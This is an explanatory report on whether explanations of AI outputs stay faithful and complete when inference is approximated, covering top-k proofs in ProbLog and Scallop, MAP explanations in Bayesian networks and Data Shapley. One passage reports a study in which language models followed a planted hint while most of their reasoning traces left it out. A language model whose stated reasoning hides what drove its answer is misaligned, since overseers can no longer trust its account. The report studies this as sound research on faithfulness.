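# Whether explanations survive the approximations used to make inference tractable

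## What does it mean for an explanation to survive an approximation?

An explanation of an AI system's output is an account of what led to that output. Depending on the system, it may be a logical proof, a ranking of the most influential inputs, a map of the parts of a neural network that produced the output, or the text a language model writes before its answer. People who oversee automated decisions by checking, correcting or contesting them rely on such accounts as evidence, and the law sometimes requires one. In the United States, a lender that refuses a loan must send the applicant an adverse action notice with the "principal reasons" for the refusal. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) argue in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* that both the wording and the purpose of the rules require those reasons to reflect the real basis of the decision.

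Working out an answer or its explanation exactly often takes too much computation. Exact inference computes an answer from every case that bears on it, whether the cases are proofs, subsets of the inputs or possible chains of reasoning. An approximation is any shortcut that replaces exact inference. Whether an explanation still describes what the decision rested on depends a good deal on whether the shortcut is used to compute the decision, the explanation or both.

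### Why exact inference is hard

The amount of computation exact inference needs is easiest to see in neurosymbolic systems, which join a neural network to a set of logical rules. *DPNL* (Valentin, Genevès and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of family relations. A network takes a short text and assigns a probability to each possible relation between the people in it. Rules then combine the relations. For example, if A is the sister of B and B is the father of C, then A is the aunt of C. A proof is a set of facts and rule applications that together suffice for a conclusion, and one conclusion can have many proofs. To find the probability that A is C's aunt, exact inference has to add up the probability of every combination of relations from which the rules yield "aunt".

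Checking one combination takes little computation, but the number of combinations grows exponentially. In a standard test task, the system sees images of two handwritten numbers and has to give their sum. *On Scaling Neurosymbolic Programming through Guided Logical Inference* (Valentin, Werner and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper from the same group, says the naive method takes 10²ᴺ operations for numbers of N digits, because each of the 2N images could show any of ten digits. For seven-digit numbers that is a hundred trillion operations, and in the 2026 experiments ProbLog, an established system for exact inference, timed out on numbers of seven or more digits. Other kinds of explanation face the same growth. An attribution gives each input a number for its contribution to the output, and some attribution methods weigh each input in combination with every subset of the others. Thirty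 inputs have over a billion subsets. A language model that chooses among 100,000 word pieces at each step can produce 10⁵⁰ different texts of ten pieces.

A sum with a huge number of terms can still be quick to compute. Lance Fortnow, a complexity theorist, compares two such sums in *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity. The determinant of an n×n matrix is a sum over every ordering of n items, but Gaussian elimination computes it in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows only as a fixed power of n. The same formula without the minus signs gives the permanent, which is #P-complete. #P is the class of counting problems that correspond to NP problems. An NP problem is to decide whether a solution exists, such as a timetable without clashes, when anyone can check a proposed solution quickly. The matching #P problem is to count the solutions. A problem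 is #P-hard if it is at least as hard as every problem in #P, and #P-complete if it also belongs to #P. Nobody has found a polynomial-time method for any #P-complete problem or proved that none exists.

Adding up the probability of all proofs is on the hard side of this line. *On the Hardness of Probabilistic Neurosymbolic Learning* (Maene, Derkinderen and De Raedt, 2024) describes the task as weighted model counting, which means listing every assignment of true and false that satisfies a formula, multiplying the probabilities within each assignment, and adding the products. Its example is the formula "(a or b) and (not b or c)", where a, b and c are true with probability 0.5, 0.1 and 0.25. Four of the eight assignments satisfy it, and the total is 0.3375 + 0.0125 + 0.1125 + 0.0125 = 0.475. With n variables there are 2ⁿ assignments. The problem is #P-complete, and even estimating the total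 within a guaranteed error is NP-hard.

Recent progress in complexity theory has done little to move this line. In October 2026 OpenAI published an algorithm that refutes the exponential-time hypothesis, the conjecture that solving 3-SAT (deciding whether any assignment satisfies a formula made of three-variable clauses) must take exponential time. Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that the algorithm also counts the satisfying assignments, in less than exponential but far more than polynomial time. Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the algorithm is an exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, which includes any input that fits in a computer's memory.

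These results describe the worst case, and particular problems can be much easier. Maene and colleagues tested approximate methods on formulas that exact solvers could already handle, and several of the approximations ran out of time or gave poor results where the exact solver d4 succeeded. So worst-case hardness does not show that a given system needed its approximation.

### The shortcuts

Beam search builds candidates step by step, keeping only the few best partial ones at each step and permanently dropping the rest. It can drop a proof that begins with an improbable fact, even if the completed proof would have been among the strongest. Scallop, a programming language for neurosymbolic systems, takes a similar approach. *Towards Probabilistic Inductive Logic Programming with Neurosymbolic Inference and Relaxation* (2024) describes it as processing only the k most likely hypotheses at intermediate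 steps. Top-k proofs are the k most probable proofs, used in place of all proofs.

Pruning removes candidates, weights or parts of a graph judged unimportant. Researchers who study neural networks prune a large network down to a circuit, a small subgraph proposed as the mechanism behind one behaviour. They often judge a part's importance by ablation, which means switching it off or replacing it to see what changes. Pruning loses nothing when a proof shows that the removed part could not have contributed. The search in *DPNL* discards regions only under that condition, but most pruning relies on an estimate instead of a proof.

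Sampling estimates the probability of a logical formula by drawing assignments at random, according to their probabilities, and recording the share that satisfies the formula. The estimate is right on average, but Maene and colleagues note that the number of draws needed for a given relative error grows as the probability shrinks, so a one-in-a-million event takes millions of draws. Sampling can overestimate or underestimate the probability, whereas a sum over the top-k proofs can only underestimate it.

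A learned approximator is a second model trained to predict the result of exact inference. It is fast because one pass through a network replaces the search, but it usually has no guarantee for individual cases.

Compression shrinks the object itself. A long reasoning trace (the text a language model writes before its answer) becomes a short one, or a large model becomes one with fewer or less precise weights. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, regard even an unshortened trace as lossy compression, since it turns computation spread across a whole network into a single sequence of words.

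### Faithful and complete

An output's decision basis is the set of factors and steps that produced it. An explanation is faithful if the factors and steps it describes belong to the decision basis and work as described. It is complete if it includes everything that made a material difference to the output.

Suppose a lender's model refuses an applicant because of a recent missed payment and a short time in their current job. A notice that gives only the missed payment is faithful but incomplete, and the applicant may pay off the debt, apply again and be refused for a reason nobody mentioned. If the notice gives both reasons but adds "too many recent credit applications", which had no effect on the score, it is complete but unfaithful, and it leads the applicant to fix something that never mattered. A notice is also unfaithful if it lists every real factor but gets the direction of one wrong,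 for example by saying that a long tenancy counted against the applicant when it counted in their favour.

Authors use these words differently. Shanklin and colleagues found that some treat "completeness" as a synonym for faithfulness. *Why Not?* (2026), on explanations for mission planning, makes completeness one part of faithfulness, along with soundness (every cited constraint is real and does what the explanation claims) and minimality (no smaller set of constraints would suffice). Separating faithfulness from completeness is a choice, made here because an approximation that leaves things out threatens completeness first, while one that guesses can also add things that were never there.

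Whether an explanation survives an approximation is harder to measure than to define. Nobody can directly read what a neural network bases its decisions on, so researchers use proxies, each with its own assumptions, as *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes. Shanklin and colleagues prove that common proxies can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. For example, the sufficiency test keeps only the factors in the explanation and checks whether the output stays the same, while the comprehensiveness test removes those factors and checks whether the output changes. Suppose an applicant has a recent default and no income, either of which alone would lead to a refusal. A notice that gives only the default passes the sufficiency test but fails the comprehensiveness test, because the model still refuses without the default. Deleting one factor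 at a time would even suggest that neither mattered. A factor therefore has to count as material if removing it, alone or along with whatever could have stood in for it, changes the output.

The difference between unfaithful and incomplete explanations also changes how one reads experiments on language models. Zaman and Srivastava gave three small open models multiple-choice questions with a hint planted in the prompt, for instance that a Stanford professor favoured a certain answer. When the models switched to the hinted answer, at least 80 percent of their reasoning traces never mentioned the hint. The usual test labels all of these traces unfaithful. Zaman and Srivastava object that leaving out one influence makes a trace incomplete, and that the steps it does state may still have contributed to the answer. The objection is sound, but it does not show that any particular trace is faithful,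 since a trace that omits the hint and invents another reason is both incomplete and unfaithful. Even a trace that is only incomplete is inadequate for someone who needs to know about the hint.

### Three places for the shortcut

In case A, the system itself uses the approximate computation to decide. *Scallop* (2023) describes such a system: when it runs with top-k proofs, the answer's probability comes only from the proofs it kept. A list of those proofs is then faithful, and it is also complete if it states the cut-off, because discarding the other proofs was one of the steps that led to the answer. But the answer may not agree with the exact rules the system is said to follow. For example, a benefits agency's prover might refuse a claimant who qualifies through many weak pieces of evidence that add up, each too improbable to make the cut. The explanation would accurately describe what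 the prover did, but the refusal would still be wrong under the agency's rules. To survive in case A, an explanation must list what the system kept, and the answer from the kept proofs must match the answer from all of them, or differ by no more than a known amount too small to matter for the decision.

In case B, the system uses the full computation to decide and shortens only the explanation, so everything the explanation omits still influenced the output. Credit notices are often like this. Shanklin and colleagues examine a procedure proposed by a US bank that picks a fixed number of reasons by their average contribution to the model's score, although the score depends on all the inputs. The omitted mass is the share of total probability or influence that the explanation does not account for. In the formula with the total of 0.475, an exact solver that reports only the most probable assignment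 accounts for 0.3375 and omits 29 percent of the total. If the solver had decided from that assignment alone, as in case A, the report would have omitted nothing, but the answer would have dropped to 0.3375.

To survive in case B, an explanation must state factors that are faithful, and the omitted factors, taken together, must be unable to change the output. If they could change it, the explanation must at least disclose how much it omits. Even a small omitted mass can change the output when the decision is close. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives a test for neural networks that replaces every internal variable outside the explanation with values drawn from a baseline and checks whether the behaviour persists. According to the same work, an explanation trimmed to the minimum may leave out variables that matter only on rare inputs, so the result may not hold beyond the inputs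 tested.

In case C, the prediction and the explanation use different approximations. *A-NeSI* (2022) trains one network to predict the answer from the input probabilities and another to propose a likely assignment of the underlying facts once the answer is given. The first network's answer does not depend on the second's proposal, so the proposed assignment can obey every rule and look sensible without having played any part in the prediction. An explanation in case C survives only if it is faithful to the approximate computation that produced the answer and omits nothing material from it. If anyone relies on the claim that the system follows certain rules, that computation must also agree with the exact one. Comparing the explanation directly with exact inference can mislead, because the two may match perfectly even though the network reached the same answer in a different way.

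Language models rarely fit a single case. When a model samples one trace and then answers from it, the trace is part of the computation, as in case A. Zaman and Srivastava tested whether the answer depends on the trace by replacing whole traces with three dots. Among traces that didn't mention the hint, the answer changed more than a fifth of the time in many settings, and up to 60 percent of the time in one. Where the answer stayed the same, the network could reach it without the text, so the trace has to meet the requirements of case B. If a second model then shortens the trace before anyone reads it, case C applies.

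## Can an approximation keep the answer but change the explanation?

It can. In a Bayesian network, an approximation can return an explanation that is almost as probable as the best one but gives every variable in it a different value. In training-data attribution, the credit assigned to a training example can differ greatly between two versions of a model that make identical predictions. Evidence from outside constructed examples suggests that such large changes are less common there.

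### The most probable explanation

A Bayesian network is a graph of uncertain quantities, called variables, with an arrow from each variable to every variable that depends on it directly. A variable's parents are the variables with arrows into it. Each variable has a table giving the probability of each of its values for every combination of its parents' values. Multiplying the matching entries, one from each table, gives the probability that all the variables take a particular set of values.

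Johan Kwisthout's *Most Frugal Explanations in Bayesian Networks* (2014) uses a medical network called ALARM as a running example. ALARM monitors patients under anaesthesia and has 37 variables, of which sixteen are findings that staff can observe, eight are diagnoses, and thirteen are intermediate variables. Suppose blood pressure and the pressure in the small vessels of the lungs are both high, and everything else looks normal. The most probable joint diagnosis is low blood volume and no other problem, with a probability of 0.58. The next most probable, at 0.11, is that nothing is wrong.

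The most probable explanation is the joint assignment of values to the explanation variables that has the highest probability given the evidence. If the network also has intermediate variables, a solver must sum the probabilities over all their values for every candidate explanation, and researchers usually call this task the MAP ("maximum a posteriori") problem. An explanation in this sense accounts for the observations, not the solver's computation. But when a system bases its advice on a diagnosis, the diagnosis is also the stated reason for the advice, and a doctor who follows the advice relies on the details of the diagnosis.

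### Four kinds of closeness

Kwisthout (2015), in *Tree-Width and the Computational Complexity of MAP Approximations in Bayesian Networks*, distinguishes four ways to approximate the best explanation:

- **By value:** the explanation's probability is close to that of the best one, either within a fixed difference or within a fixed ratio.
- **By structure:** the explanation differs from the best one in at most a given number of variables. This number is the Hamming distance between the two.
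- **By rank:** the explanation is among the m most probable ones.
- **By expectation:** a randomized method returns the best explanation with high probability, but guarantees nothing about the result when it misses.

An example from Kwisthout's *Structure Approximation of Most Probable Explanations in Bayesian Networks* (2013) separates the first two. The variables X₁ to Xₙ are each true or false with equal probability. Another variable, V, is true with probability 1 if every X is true, 1−ε if every X is false, and 0 otherwise. For example, the Xs could be valves that are open or shut, and V could be a warning light.

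Suppose the light comes on. Each setting of the valves has a prior probability of 2⁻ⁿ, so its joint probability with the light being on is 2⁻ⁿ if all valves are open, (1−ε)2⁻ⁿ if all are shut, and zero if the setting is mixed. Dividing by the sum gives posterior probabilities of 1/(2−ε) for all open and (1−ε)/(2−ε) for all shut. If ε is 0.02, these are 0.505 and 0.495.

"All shut" ranks second out of 2ⁿ explanations and is an excellent approximation by value, since the best explanation is only 1.02 times as probable. But it is the worst possible approximation by structure, because it is wrong about every valve. Closeness in structure doesn't guarantee closeness in value either, since an explanation that is wrong about only one valve has probability zero.

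Even the exact answer is a poor explanation here, because "all open" on its own has an omitted mass of 49.5 percent and an engineer needs to know about both possibilities. One remedy is to ask for several plausible explanations that differ from one another. *Finding Dissimilar Explanations in Bayesian Networks* (2018) examines the complexity of this problem, which cannot be easy in general because finding even one plausible explanation can be hard.

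### How hard each kind is to guarantee

A problem is NP-hard if it is at least as hard as every problem in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are quick to check. No polynomial-time method can solve an NP-hard problem unless P = NP, which would make every problem in NP quick to solve. All four kinds of approximation are intractable in this sense or a closely related one, even when each variable in the network has few values and few parents. Kwisthout reports that Abdelbar and Hedetniemi (1998) proved this for relative value approximation, and the other proofs are Kwisthout's own.

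| Kind | What no polynomial-time method can guarantee | Networks for which this holds |
|---|---|---|
| Value, by ratio | A probability within any constant factor of the best | Two values per variable, at most three parents, no evidence |
| Value, by difference | A probability above a fixed threshold, however low | Two values, at most two parents, one observed variable, no intermediate variables |
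| Structure | The correct value of even one variable | Three values, at most six parents, no intermediate variables |
| Rank | One of the m best, for any constant m | Two values, at most two parents, one observed variable, no intermediate variables |
| Expectation | The best explanation, with a chance of error safely below one half | Same as for rank |

The structure result matters most for explanations, but it applies only when the method must identify which variable it has right. Otherwise the task is trivial, because a random guess about fifty valves will almost certainly be right about some of them. When every variable has two values, guessing gets half of them right on average, and Kwisthout shows that no polynomial-time method can guarantee a better result. Ordered values, such as small, normal and tall, help only a little. With five ordered values per variable, no polynomial-time method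 can guarantee a total error smaller than one step per variable.

The proof of the single-variable result turns any 3-SAT formula into a network. Each variable of the formula becomes a network variable that can be true, false or blank (written #). Each clause becomes a variable that the evidence fixes as true. A clause variable has probability 1 of being true if its own three variables satisfy the clause and none of the preceding clause's three variables is blank. If all six are blank, the probability is tiny, less than 1 in 2ⁿ. In every other case it is 0.

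An explanation therefore cannot mix blanks and truth values. Any assignment that satisfies the formula is more probable than the all-blank explanation, so the all-blank explanation is best exactly when the formula has no solution. Knowing the value of one variable in the best explanation is thus enough to tell whether the formula has a solution. As with the valves, the rival explanations have nothing in common, but here finding the better one requires solving 3-SAT.

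For rank, Kwisthout adds a variable that is connected to nothing and has m equally probable values. The m best explanations then differ only in this irrelevant variable, so a method that finds any of them has found the best. For the expectation result, if a fast randomized method were right noticeably more than half the time, running it many times and taking the majority answer would make errors as rare as desired. Every NP problem would then have a fast randomized solution, which complexity theorists consider very unlikely.

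### What the refuted hypothesis takes away

Kwisthout's 2015 paper also contains theorems that rest on the exponential-time hypothesis. They concern tree-width, a measure of how tangled a network is. Tree-width is one less than the number of variables in the largest group that a solver has to handle together, under the best possible grouping. Exact inference is fast when tree-width is low and variables have few values. Kwisthout proved that, if the hypothesis is true, no general-purpose method can efficiently approximate by value, structure or rank on networks with high tree-width. Many people had hoped that approximation would be fast on these networks, since it often seems to work there.

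In 2015 that was strong evidence against such a method, but it stopped being evidence in October 2026, when OpenAI refuted the hypothesis. Anthropic's *A 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) then gave a second refutation, with a proof formalized in the proof checker Lean. The theorems are still valid as implications, but they no longer rule anything out. As Fortnow points out on Computational Complexity, the failure of the hypothesis does not make its consequences false. Whether efficient approximation by value, structure or rank needs low tree-width is an open question again.

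The NP-hardness results are unaffected, because they require only that P ≠ NP. Kwisthout noted in 2015 that an algorithm for 3-SAT could refute the exponential-time hypothesis without running in polynomial time, and the new algorithm does this. Its running time grows roughly as 2 to the power n·log log n/√(log n). Fortnow adds that it brings nothing new for problems such as the travelling salesman, because translating them into 3-SAT adds too many variables. It also makes no difference to software that runs on real networks, given the input sizes Szeider calculated.

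One positive result does not depend on the hypothesis. Suppose there is no evidence, and the question is whether a single yes-or-no variable with no outgoing arrows is more likely true than false. Simulating the network from top to bottom and counting the outcomes answers this at any tree-width. If the variable is true with probability q, an error rate below δ takes about ln(1/√δ)/(q−½)² simulations, so more are needed as the two answers become closer to equally likely. For a 5 percent error rate, that is ten simulations when q is 0.9 and about 59,000 when q is 0.505, the probability of the better explanation in the valve example.

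### Typical networks

A network built to encode 3-SAT looks nothing like a medical network, so worst-case results cannot show that approximations usually fail. Kwisthout's own experiments give a better idea of ordinary cases. His heuristic, the Most Frugal Explanation, is based on the observation that most intermediate variables hardly ever affect which explanation is best. It sums probabilities only over the variables judged relevant and gives the rest random values. It then finds the best explanation for those values, repeats the process several times with new random values, and returns the explanation that was best most often.

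This procedure can go wrong even with unlimited samples. Kwisthout gives a small example with three possible explanations and one intermediate variable that has three equally likely values. The first explanation has probabilities of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.1 under those values, and the second has 0.3, 0.3 and 0.6. The second has the higher average probability, 0.4 compared with 0.3, but the first wins the vote two to one.

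To see how much this matters, he generated 100 random networks of 40 variables, each with five explanation variables, five observed variables and 30 intermediate ones. He obtained results for 91 of the networks. An intermediate variable's relevance is the share of settings of the other intermediate variables in which changing its value changes the best explanation. The table gives averages for four choices of which variables to treat as relevant.

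| Variables treated as relevant | Probability relative to the best | Rank | Variables wrong, out of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.66 | 25.9 | 2.05 |
| The five most relevant | 0.82 | 10.7 | 1.30 |
| Relevance above 0.25 (about 15) | 0.91 | 4.6 | 0.79 |
| Relevance above 0 (about 16) | 0.92 | 4.1 | 0.75 |

These results are far better than the worst case, and the three measures mostly improve together. Still, judging the heuristic by probability alone makes it look better than it is. With the five most relevant variables, its explanation was 82 percent as probable as the best one, yet it gave the wrong values for about a quarter of the variables it was supposed to explain. Results varied widely between networks. In one, the heuristic chose the second-best explanation, which differed from the best in a single variable and was 96.5 percent as probable. In another, the explanation that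 won most often did so in only 3 percent of samples, so choosing it with confidence would have required a huge number of samples.

The best explanation had an average probability of only 0.0245 in these networks, so reporting it alone would leave out more than 97 percent of the probability on average, even if the search were exact. For someone overseeing such a system, this omission may matter more than whether the solver found the best explanation or the fourth best.

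Random networks may not resemble real ones. In a follow-up, *Speeding up approximate MAP by applying domain knowledge about relevant variables*, Kwisthout tested the heuristic on ALARM and three other standard networks, for barley growing, physics tutoring and hail forecasting. With relevance worked out in advance, the heuristic got an average of 0.70 of ALARM's eight diagnoses wrong, and 1.84 of five variables in the hail network. Annealed MAP, an established local search method, did much better, with averages of 0.08 and 0.70. On ALARM, Kwisthout also compared the explanations' probability and rank, and the methods came in the same order on these as on the number of wrong diagnoses. There, unlike in the valve example, doing better on value went with doing better on structure.

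Exact inference was faster than Annealed MAP on all four networks, taking 1.5 seconds on the barley network compared with 121, so there was no reason to approximate at the explanation sizes tested. Kwisthout kept the explanations small in these runs, with four or five variables in every network except ALARM, because his software library lacked an efficient method for exact MAP inference. He calls the results inconclusive.

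### Data Shapley

Attribution gives a more recent version of the same problem. Data Shapley assigns each training example a value for its contribution to a model's performance. Imagine adding the training examples one at a time in random order, retraining after each addition, and noting how much the test score changes when a particular example joins. Its Data Shapley value is the average of that change over all possible orders. (Shapley values of input features use the same formula, with features in place of examples.)

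With n examples there are n! orders, and each step needs a newly trained model. Sampling avoids going through every order, and FreeShap, a method from 2024, avoids the repeated training by using kernel regression instead. A kernel is a table of similarity scores for every pair of examples, based here on how each example would change the network's output. Solving a system of linear equations then gives predictions for any subset of the data. These systems are still large, and *On the Low Rank Theory of Data Shapley* (Shin, Rho and Kang, 2026) studies what happens when a simpler, low-rank table replaces the full one. If the deployed model was trained in the ordinary way, this is a case C explanation, because the attribution comes from a different approximation than the prediction.

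Their first finding is reassuring. If K is the exact kernel for the training data and L its approximation, the error in any single example's value is at most

C · (1 + ln n)/n · ‖K − L‖,

where ‖K − L‖ is the largest factor by which the difference between the tables can stretch a vector. The reasoning goes subset by subset. For a subset of s examples, the error in the predictions is at most proportional to ‖K − L‖/s, and averaging 1/s over all subset sizes gives the factor (1 + ln n)/n. A close kernel therefore guarantees close values.

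The guarantee can be weak in practice. The values average about 1/n, so an error is harmless only if it is well below that. C also grows quickly as regularization, the penalty that keeps a model from fitting its data too closely, gets weaker. With similarity scores of at most 1 and a penalty of 0.1, C is 4,400. For 2,000 examples, the bound then keeps the error below an average value only if ‖K − L‖ is below about 0.00003.

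Matching predictions do not guarantee matching Shapley values. Shin and colleagues prove that if the kernel can change in a direction that leaves the full-data predictions fixed but moves the Shapley values, then no bound on the prediction error can bound the error in the Shapley values. The full-data prediction depends only on the whole training set, whereas a Shapley value depends on all its subsets, so errors that cancel on the full set can remain on smaller ones.

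Their example has two clusters of training examples, with a similarity of 1 between examples in the same cluster and 0 between examples in different clusters. Cluster A is large, and all its labels are 0. Cluster B is small, with half its labels +1 and half −1. Only B affects predictions for the test points, and because its labels cancel, the model trained on everything predicts 0.

The Nyström method approximates a kernel from a few randomly chosen "landmark" examples. With 1,000 examples, ten of them in cluster B, and ten landmarks, there is a 90 percent chance that every landmark falls in cluster A. The approximate kernel then loses all similarity within B. The prediction from the full data is still exactly 0, but predictions from smaller subsets are badly wrong. For a subset containing one B example labelled +1, with a penalty of 0.1, the exact kernel predicts 0.91 for the test point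 that resembles B, and the approximate one predicts 10. The resulting errors in the values of B's examples are of the same order as the values. Eigendecomposition instead keeps the strongest patterns in the whole kernel table, and it reproduces this kernel exactly with two patterns.

The example is artificial, but a milder form of the effect appears with real models. Shin and colleagues tested the language models BERT and Llama-2 on seven text datasets and an image classifier on one image dataset. For BERT on 2,000 film-review sentences, eigendecomposition and Nyström had similar prediction errors, although their kernel errors differed substantially. As the approximation got finer, the errors in the Shapley values fell steadily under eigendecomposition. Under Nyström, they levelled off or rose at some settings and depended heavily on which landmarks were drawn.

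LRFShap, the method that Shin and colleagues propose, is up to 22.32 times as fast as FreeShap. It reached that speedup with BERT on a dataset of sentence pairs, using a kernel whose rank was 1 percent of the full size. The speedup was as low as 1.41 times for Llama-2 on one dataset, and LRFShap can be slower than FreeShap if the rank is too high. The reported speedups include only settings in which LRFShap selected training data about as well as FreeShap, meaning that a model trained on the examples with the highest values was at most 0.01 less accurate, averaged over selections of 1 to 20 percent of the data.

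That tests the answer, and two sets of values can pass it while disagreeing about individual examples. Part of the speedup also comes from computing the values differently. Both methods stop working through an order once the accuracy is close enough to that of the full dataset, and they give every remaining example in that order a contribution of zero. On the film reviews, the lowest-rank kernel reached this point sooner than the full one, so more examples got a zero. A developer choosing training data can accept that, but someone who wants to know whether a particular document influenced the model needs a direct comparison of the values. Even FreeShap's own values only approximate those that real retraining would give.

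## What does a logical prover lose when it keeps only its best proofs?

A prover that keeps only its best proofs mainly loses the alternative proofs. A few good proofs are often enough to reach the right answer, but they don't show whether the answer would have been the same if one of the cited facts had been false. The damage is greater if the prover also discards proofs while a neural network is learning from it. The network can then learn a wrong interpretation of its inputs, and when it does, even the best proof will cite false facts.

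### Probabilistic logic programs

ProbLog is a logic programming language in which facts have probabilities. In *On the Efficient Execution of ProbLog Programs*, Kimmig, Santos Costa and colleagues define a query's probability as the chance that the rules give at least one proof of it from a randomly drawn set of facts. Each fact is included in the draw independently, with its own probability.

The coins are independent, so the probability of a single proof is the product of the probabilities of its facts. Adding these probabilities gives the wrong total because several proofs can hold in the same draw. In one of the paper's examples, a hub connects to a target directly, with probability 0.9, and also through another node, with probability 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. The sum is 1.3, which can't be a probability. The second route adds to the total only in the tenth of draws where the direct link is missing,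 so the right answer is 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.94.

Correcting for overlap takes a lot of computation when there are many proofs. Kimmig and colleagues do it with binary decision diagrams, which store a logical formula as a branching graph and merge repeated parts. They report that the method works for tens of thousands of proofs, but even a network with a few dozen links can easily have a million paths between two nodes.

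DeepProbLog is a version of ProbLog in which a neural network supplies some of the probabilities. In *Approximate Inference for Neural Probabilistic Logic Programming*, Manhaeve, Marra and De Raedt illustrate it with the query of whether two handwritten digits add up to 1. The network gives the first image a probability of 0.8 of being a 0 and 0.1 of being a 1, and the second image 0.2 of being a 0 and 0.6 of being a 1. The query has two proofs, 0 + 1 with probability 0.48 and 1 + 0 with probability 0.02. Each image can show only one digit, so the proofs exclude each other and their probabilities can be added, which gives 0.5.

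The same calculation can train the network to recognise digits without labels for individual images. Each training example is a pair of images with the correct sum of their digits, and training adjusts the network to make that sum more probable.

### An example with three proofs

Suppose a benefits agency uses a prover to decide whether a claimant lives at a certain address, and the answer is yes if the probability is at least 0.4. A neural network has read the scanned documents and supplies four facts:

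- **a:** the letter is addressed to the claimant (0.9)
- **b:** the letter is about rent (0.6)
- **c:** the letter mentions council tax (0.5)
- **d:** the electoral register lists the claimant at the address (0.44)

The rules accept a letter to the claimant about rent, a letter to the claimant that mentions council tax, or an entry in the register. The proofs are therefore {a, b} with probability 0.54, {a, c} with 0.45 and {d} with 0.44. The letter proves residence if a and at least one of b and c are true, which has probability 0.9 × (1 − 0.4 × 0.5) = 0.72. The probability that either the letter or the register proves it is 1 − 0.28 × 0.56 = 0.8432, so the answer is yes.

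The two most probable proofs, {a, b} and {a, c}, give 0.72, and the answer is still yes, but both need a. If the letter turns out to have been for someone else, the register alone gives 0.44 and the answer is still yes. An official who had seen only those two proofs as the explanation would wrongly conclude that the claim fails.

The proofs {a, b} and {d} avoid this error. They also give a higher probability, 0.7424, although {d} is the least probable of the three proofs. This pair correctly predicts what happens when any single fact is false, but its prediction is wrong when b and d are both false.

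| Proofs kept | Probability | If a is false | If b and d are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 0.8432 | 0.44, yes | 0.45, yes |
| {a, b} and {a, c} | 0.72 | 0, no | 0.45, yes |
| {a, b} and {d} | 0.7424 | 0.44, yes | 0, no |

In case A, where the prover itself decides from the two most probable proofs, the list accurately shows how the prover arrived at 0.72, and the prover's answer matches the exact one. The official's conclusion is still wrong if the prover searches again after the correction, because it will then find {d}. The conclusion would be right only for a prover that stores its two proofs and updates their probabilities, and that prover would wrongly refuse the claim.

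In case B, the prover decides from all three proofs but shows only two, omitting 0.1232 of the total mass of 0.8432, or about 15 percent. The explanation is faithful but incomplete. The register entry is material because the answer changes to no when both it and a are removed. By the same test, c is also material, so only the full list of three proofs is complete.

### Choosing which proofs to keep

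The simplest rule, k-best, finds the k most probable proofs and calculates the exact probability that at least one of them holds. The search extends partial proofs one step at a time and abandons any whose probability drops below that of the kth best complete proof found so far. Adding facts can only make a proof less probable, so this pruning never loses one of the k best.

Kimmig and colleagues give an example that extends the network above. A start node leads to the hub either directly, with probability 0.8, or by a detour, with probability 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42. There are now four paths from start to target, with probabilities of 0.72, 0.378, 0.32 and 0.168. The computed probability of reaching the target is 0.72 with only the best path, 0.7956 with the best two, 0.8276 with the best three, and 0.83096 with all four.

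Two paths thus account for 96 percent of the total, but both use the direct link from hub to target. If that link does not exist, an approximation based on these two paths puts the probability of a connection between start and target at zero, when it is actually 0.354. ProbLog's developers built it to mine biological networks, whose nodes include genes and proteins. A biologist who read only the top two paths might expect blocking the interaction between hub and target to cut the connection.

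K-best can also waste its k places on near-duplicate proofs. K-optimal, which Manhaeve and colleagues describe as a refinement of k-best, instead adds whichever proof most increases the combined probability. In the benefits example, it starts with {a, b}, which has a probability of 0.54. It then chooses {d}, which adds 0.2024, over {a, c}, which would add 0.18.

This procedure is greedy, since it never reconsiders an earlier choice, but the combined probability of its k proofs is guaranteed to be at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63 percent, of the highest that any k proofs could reach. The guarantee holds because a proof never adds more probability to a set than to a smaller part of that set. Adding all k proofs from the best possible set would close the gap between the current probability and the best one, so at least one of those proofs would close at least 1/k of the gap on its own. The greedy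 choice does at least as well. After k steps, at most (1 − 1/k)ᵏ of the original gap remains, which is less than 1/e.

The guarantee compares k-optimal only with other sets of k proofs. If the probability is spread thinly over thousands of proofs, even the best ten may give a value far below the exact one. K-optimal tends to choose more varied proofs because overlapping ones add little, but it doesn't look for proofs that would survive the loss of a particular fact. In the network example, it picks the same two paths as k-best and has the same blind spot. To find out what happens without a certain fact, one has to set that fact to false and run the prover again.

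### Scallop's filter at every step

K-best and k-optimal judge complete proofs, while Scallop works upwards from the facts and filters proofs as it goes. It attaches a set of proofs to every fact it derives. When a rule needs two facts, Scallop joins each proof of the first to each proof of the second and discards contradictory combinations, such as one that requires the same image to show both a 3 and a 5. When several rules lead to the same fact, it pools their proofs. After each of these operations, it keeps only the k most probable proofs.

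As in beam search, the filter can remove a proof that would have been best in the end. Suppose a network assigns a digit a probability of 0.6 of being a 3 and 0.4 of being a 5, and the query is whether the digit is both odd and greater than 4. With k = 1, Scallop keeps only "it is a 3" as the proof that the digit is odd. The only proof that the digit is greater than 4 is "it is a 5". These two proofs contradict each other, so no proof of the query is left, and the query gets a probability of 0 instead of 0.4.

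*Scallop* guarantees the true top k proofs only for programs without mutually exclusive facts, which excludes most programs that use a digit classifier. Even then, the guarantee holds only if the proofs that Scallop joins share no facts. Suppose p follows from x (probability 0.6) or from y (0.5), q follows only from y, and the query needs both p and q. The best proof is y alone, with a probability of 0.5. But with k = 1, the filter keeps x as the proof of p, so the final proof is {x, y}, with a probability of 0.3. An explanation based on that proof would accurately describe the run, but it would cite x, which the query doesn't need.

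The paper tested Scallop against DeepProbLog on adding and sorting handwritten digits. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Task | Most proofs for one answer | Scallop, k = 1 | Scallop, k = 3 | Scallop, k = 10 | DeepProbLog |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add two digits | 10 | 97.5 | 96.9 | 96.3 | 96.8 |
| Add three digits | 75 | 95.3 | 95.4 | 95.8 | 95.6 |
| Add four digits | 670 | 47.1 | 95.5 | 95.1 | Too slow |
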